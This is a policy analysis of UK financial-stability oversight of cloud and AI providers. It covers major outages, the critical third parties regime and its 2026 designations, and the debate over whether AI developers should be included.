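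The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She described plans to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. The Bank was also working on simulations of the conditions in which AI trading agents might buy or sell together. The AI Consortium, a group of experts from industry and the authorities, was studying dependence on outside model providers.

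Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the industry simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider in October 2026, and that the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. Such exercises can show whether firms' fallbacks work when many firms need help at once. They are less suited to finding a shared error in lending models, which would require comparing the models' decisions on the same loans.

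In November the FPC judged that the critical third parties regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers the Treasury has designated, would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. One likely reason is that supervising a company can make its service more reliable while its model's errors remain just as similar to those of other models. Designating a supplier also gives regulators little control over a model that banks have already downloaded and run themselves.

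## What outages have shown and how the UK oversees providers

Between July 2024 and October 2026, three large technology failures disrupted UK financial services. Each began with a single fault at one supplier, as in the FPC's outage scenario, but none began in an AI model. By the third, UK regulators had started to oversee the largest cloud providers directly.

### Three failures

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many could not restart normally, and staff often had to delete the faulty file from each machine by hand, which took some organisations days. The failure interrupted the London Stock Exchange's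 service for publishing company announcements, though share trading continued.

On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and wiped the address record of a database service in Virginia, so other programs could no longer find it. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but the failure had disrupted other Amazon services that relied on the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of Lloyds Banking Group, had trouble reaching their accounts.

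Exactly a year later, a power failure hit Google Cloud in London. Google divides its London region into three zones in separate facilities, so that a problem in one should leave the others working. According to Google's preliminary report, summarised in *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* (Heaton, 2026), one zone lost mains power at 06:53 and ran on batteries until 07:00. Diesel generators should have taken over, but the main control system and its backup both failed to start them.

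Google said the incident lasted 6 hours and 10 minutes. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026) gives 7 hours and 52 minutes, based on Google's status record. The shorter period appears to end when most customers' systems were recovering, and the longer one appears to end when Google closed the incident.

For several hours, customers of the digital bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money. The failure in London also seems to have affected services in Singapore, where Revolut listed 27 as partly unavailable. Revolut's public notice did not give a cause, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Google outage caused the problems. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers had trouble logging in that day. Heaton lists this among the outage's effects, but EconoTimes notes that neither bank attributed its problems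 to Google.

The three cases show that one fault can reach many firms, including some far from where it occurs. They also show that a bank may take much longer to recover than its provider takes to fix the fault. According to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 5pm. That was almost four hours after the incident ended by Google's shorter measure. A bank that plans only for its provider's repair time will underestimate the disruption to its customers.

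There is no public evidence that any of the three failures threatened financial stability. Markets kept trading, most banks could still make payments, and the cloud outages ended within a day. A longer failure, or one at a provider that more of the large banks used, could have done far more harm. The cases also provide no evidence about the risk of a flawed lending model leading many lenders to make the same mistake, because their causes were a bad software update, a missing address record and a generator that didn't start.

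### Outages of AI models

Although AI model providers do have outages, there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which one stopped a UK financial firm from delivering a vital service. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT and its service for software developers returned errors for much of a day.

Financial firms may have avoided serious harm because few had put third-party AI models into core work. If an AI customer-service assistant stops working for an afternoon, staff may take more calls. Firms rarely disclose which supplier's model is inside a product, though, so outsiders could easily miss a case where an outage did serious harm.

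A second AI model is not always a sufficient backup. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, left users unable to reach either ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A bank that kept one as a substitute for the other could have lost both, even though they come from competing developers.

### Whether a large provider is safer

Large cloud providers can afford more engineers, spare equipment and security staff than most banks. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, acknowledged in a statement carried by FF News (2023) that well-managed outsourcing can "boost operational resilience". But he warned that when a few suppliers serve many firms, a failure could have a major impact.

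Banks' own record of technology failures supports the case for outsourcing. Nine large banks and building societies had 158 failures in about two years, totalling at least 803 hours, according to figures the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in March 2025. That is an average of about five hours per failure and roughly 40 hours a year per firm. The figures show that keeping systems in-house would not guarantee reliability, but they don't measure how reliable the banks' own machines were, because some failures may have started with outside suppliers and many affected only part of a bank's service.

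But each bank's average downtime doesn't show how many banks fail together. If all banks moved to the same, more reliable provider, each could have less downtime while a simultaneous failure became more likely.

Using several providers can help, depending on how a bank divides the work. Suppose each provider is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated. If a bank runs payments with one provider and its fraud checks with another, it needs both, so its service is down for nearly 18 hours a year, but if it can run the whole service on either provider, the downtime is about half a minute a year.

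The second arrangement is expensive. The bank must keep data up to date in two places, employ people who know both systems and regularly test the switch between them. The half-minute figure is also too optimistic, because one fault can affect both providers, as the Cloudflare outage affected two AI developers.

A bank can reduce the cost by duplicating only its most important services. Monzo, another digital bank, runs its main systems on Amazon's cloud and keeps a separate, much simpler backup bank on Google's. The backup handles essentials such as card payments and transfers, and Monzo has said it costs about 1% as much as the main system. That suggests a bank can have a useful fallback without doubling its technology bill, though an older bank with more complicated systems might find one harder to build.

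### How the UK came to oversee suppliers

Regulators long had authority over banks but not over the technology companies that served them. If a cloud provider had a weakness, regulators could press its customers to address it, but no single customer had much influence over a global company. In 2021 the FPC concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability and that dealing with the risk would probably require new legislation.

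The government announced its plan for a critical third parties regime in 2022, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 provided the legal framework (HM Treasury, 2024). According to the FCA, the regulators consulted on detailed rules from December 2023 to March 2024, published the final version on 12 November 2024 and brought it into force on 1 January 2025. The rules bind a company only after the Treasury designates it, and no company had been designated when they took effect.

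The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It considers how important those services are to firms' essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. It usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators, though it doesn't need one. It consults the supplier before designating it and can remove the designation later.

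The Bank of England, PRA and FCA then oversee the provider jointly. The provider must follow six fundamental rules, including acting with integrity and care, managing risks effectively and being open with the regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules to the high-level principles that regulated financial firms follow. More detailed rules cover cyber security, changes to technology, risks from the provider's own suppliers and the orderly ending of a service.

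A designated provider must also identify what each important service depends on and test whether it could keep the service running through severe disruption. It must report serious incidents in stages to the regulators and affected customers. An early report lets banks start their fallbacks before the provider knows the full cause. Regulators can demand information, commission expert reviews and take enforcement action, as set out in the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

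This oversight covers only a provider's systemic services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designation is not an official endorsement, and the rules restrict how a company may refer to its status in public, partly to stop it from suggesting otherwise and attracting still more customers.

Banks and insurers remain responsible for choosing suppliers, checking their work and planning in case they fail. When a fault at Google stops Revolut's cards from working, customers and regulators can still hold Revolut to account. TLT reports that from March 2027, firms must notify regulators of important third-party arrangements and submit an annual register of them through a common system.

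### From no designations to nine

The regime went more than 18 months without a designated provider. After the Amazon outage in October 2025, Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, wrote to the Treasury to ask why it had not designated Amazon. On 4 November the City Minister, Lucy Rigby, told the committee she expected the first designation within a year, as Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025) reports.

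In its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the committee said it was "not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow". It called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and on the FPC to use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury if progress stalled.

In her April reply, Breeden wrote that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed and that preparations were advancing. She also confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. She wrote that the FPC would continue to monitor the regime, but she did not commit it to a formal recommendation.

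The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, and oversight began three days later. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The designations came before both the committee's deadline and the date Rigby had given.

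Designation did not prevent the Google outage about three months later, but regulators had had little time to find and correct a weakness in a data centre's backup power. The response to the outage is a better test of designation. Regulators can now demand answers from Google itself, including why the failure of one zone caused errors elsewhere in the region. The FCA was in contact with Google and affected firms on the day of the outage.

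On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the number of designated companies to remain small. BlackRock sells investment management technology, and Form3 provides payments technology that it runs on several cloud providers. A bank that uses Form3 is less exposed to the failure of one cloud provider, but it also depends on Form3.

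The regulators have not yet decided how to recover the cost of overseeing providers. They are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The European Union moved faster than the UK. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, the same month as the UK rules. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). UK and EU regulators signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026, which should help them share information about providers they both oversee.

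### Whether the regime covers AI models

None of the nine designated companies is a standalone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models, but the Treasury and regulators presented them as cloud and technology providers. The Treasury has met only part of the committee's request, which also covered the major AI providers.

A model sold through a designated cloud provider comes under oversight only if that service is itself systemic, and the official announcements do not list the services that qualify. Regulators could have grounds to include a model sold by Microsoft if many banks came to use it for essential payments, but they would have a much weaker case for including one that drafts internal emails.

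Overseeing cloud providers can still indirectly protect the models they host. If a bank rents an Anthropic model through Amazon, the model may run on cloud services that regulators oversee, and Amazon must manage risks from the suppliers that support its systemic services. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, its contract is with a company outside the regime, even if the model runs on the same machines.

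### What remains in dispute

MPs and regulators disagree about how soon the authorities should act. The committee's case is strongest for cloud computing, where there was already clear evidence of dependence. In the 2024 survey, three companies accounted for 73% of firms' mentions of cloud providers. The authorities had still not designated Amazon when its services failed, more than nine months after the rules took effect.

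To designate a standalone AI developer, the Treasury would have to show that losing its services could threaten the financial system. This was hard to show in early 2026, when the FPC found little use of advanced AI in core financial decisions. Waiting for stronger evidence avoids regulating companies whose failure would cause only inconvenience. But gathering evidence and designating a company take time, and banks' use of AI could grow quickly in the meantime.

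Regulators also argue that existing rules cover much of the risk. Those rules apply to a bank's use of a model regardless of the technology behind it, and in 2023 the PRA added principles for managing model risk that take account of AI. Breeden notes that industry welcomed this flexible approach. Firms have an interest in avoiding new requirements, so their support is weak evidence in its favour, but rules written for one kind of AI could quickly go out of date.

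Existing rules work less well when a bank lacks the information it needs to follow them. In February 2026, members of the AI Consortium warned that firms may have little insight into a vendor's model or its update schedule, and that vendors often make changes at short notice (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If many banks receive the same faulty update at once, each may be responsible for the consequences even though none could have delayed it.

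The group is working with an industry taskforce to make AI supply chains more transparent, so that a bank can see which models, data and cloud services support a product. The bank could then discover that two apparently separate suppliers rely on the same cloud. Transparency alone would not give the bank the right to refuse an update. The members include employees of Amazon and Microsoft. They know how the supply chain works, but their employers have a commercial interest in the outcome. The members' discussions do not represent official policy.

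The trade body techUK puts more emphasis on competition. Its November 2026 paper, described in Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), examines how wider choice among cloud and AI suppliers could support growth in financial services. techUK argues that control matters more than ownership. If so, the UK can avoid the expense of building domestic alternatives to every large provider. This position also suits the global technology companies among techUK's members.

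Customers' control over cloud services they don't own depends on being able to leave. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, but the regulator also found technical and commercial barriers to switching. Banks would have more of the choice techUK wants if rules made it cheaper to move data, or if their software could run on more than one cloud.
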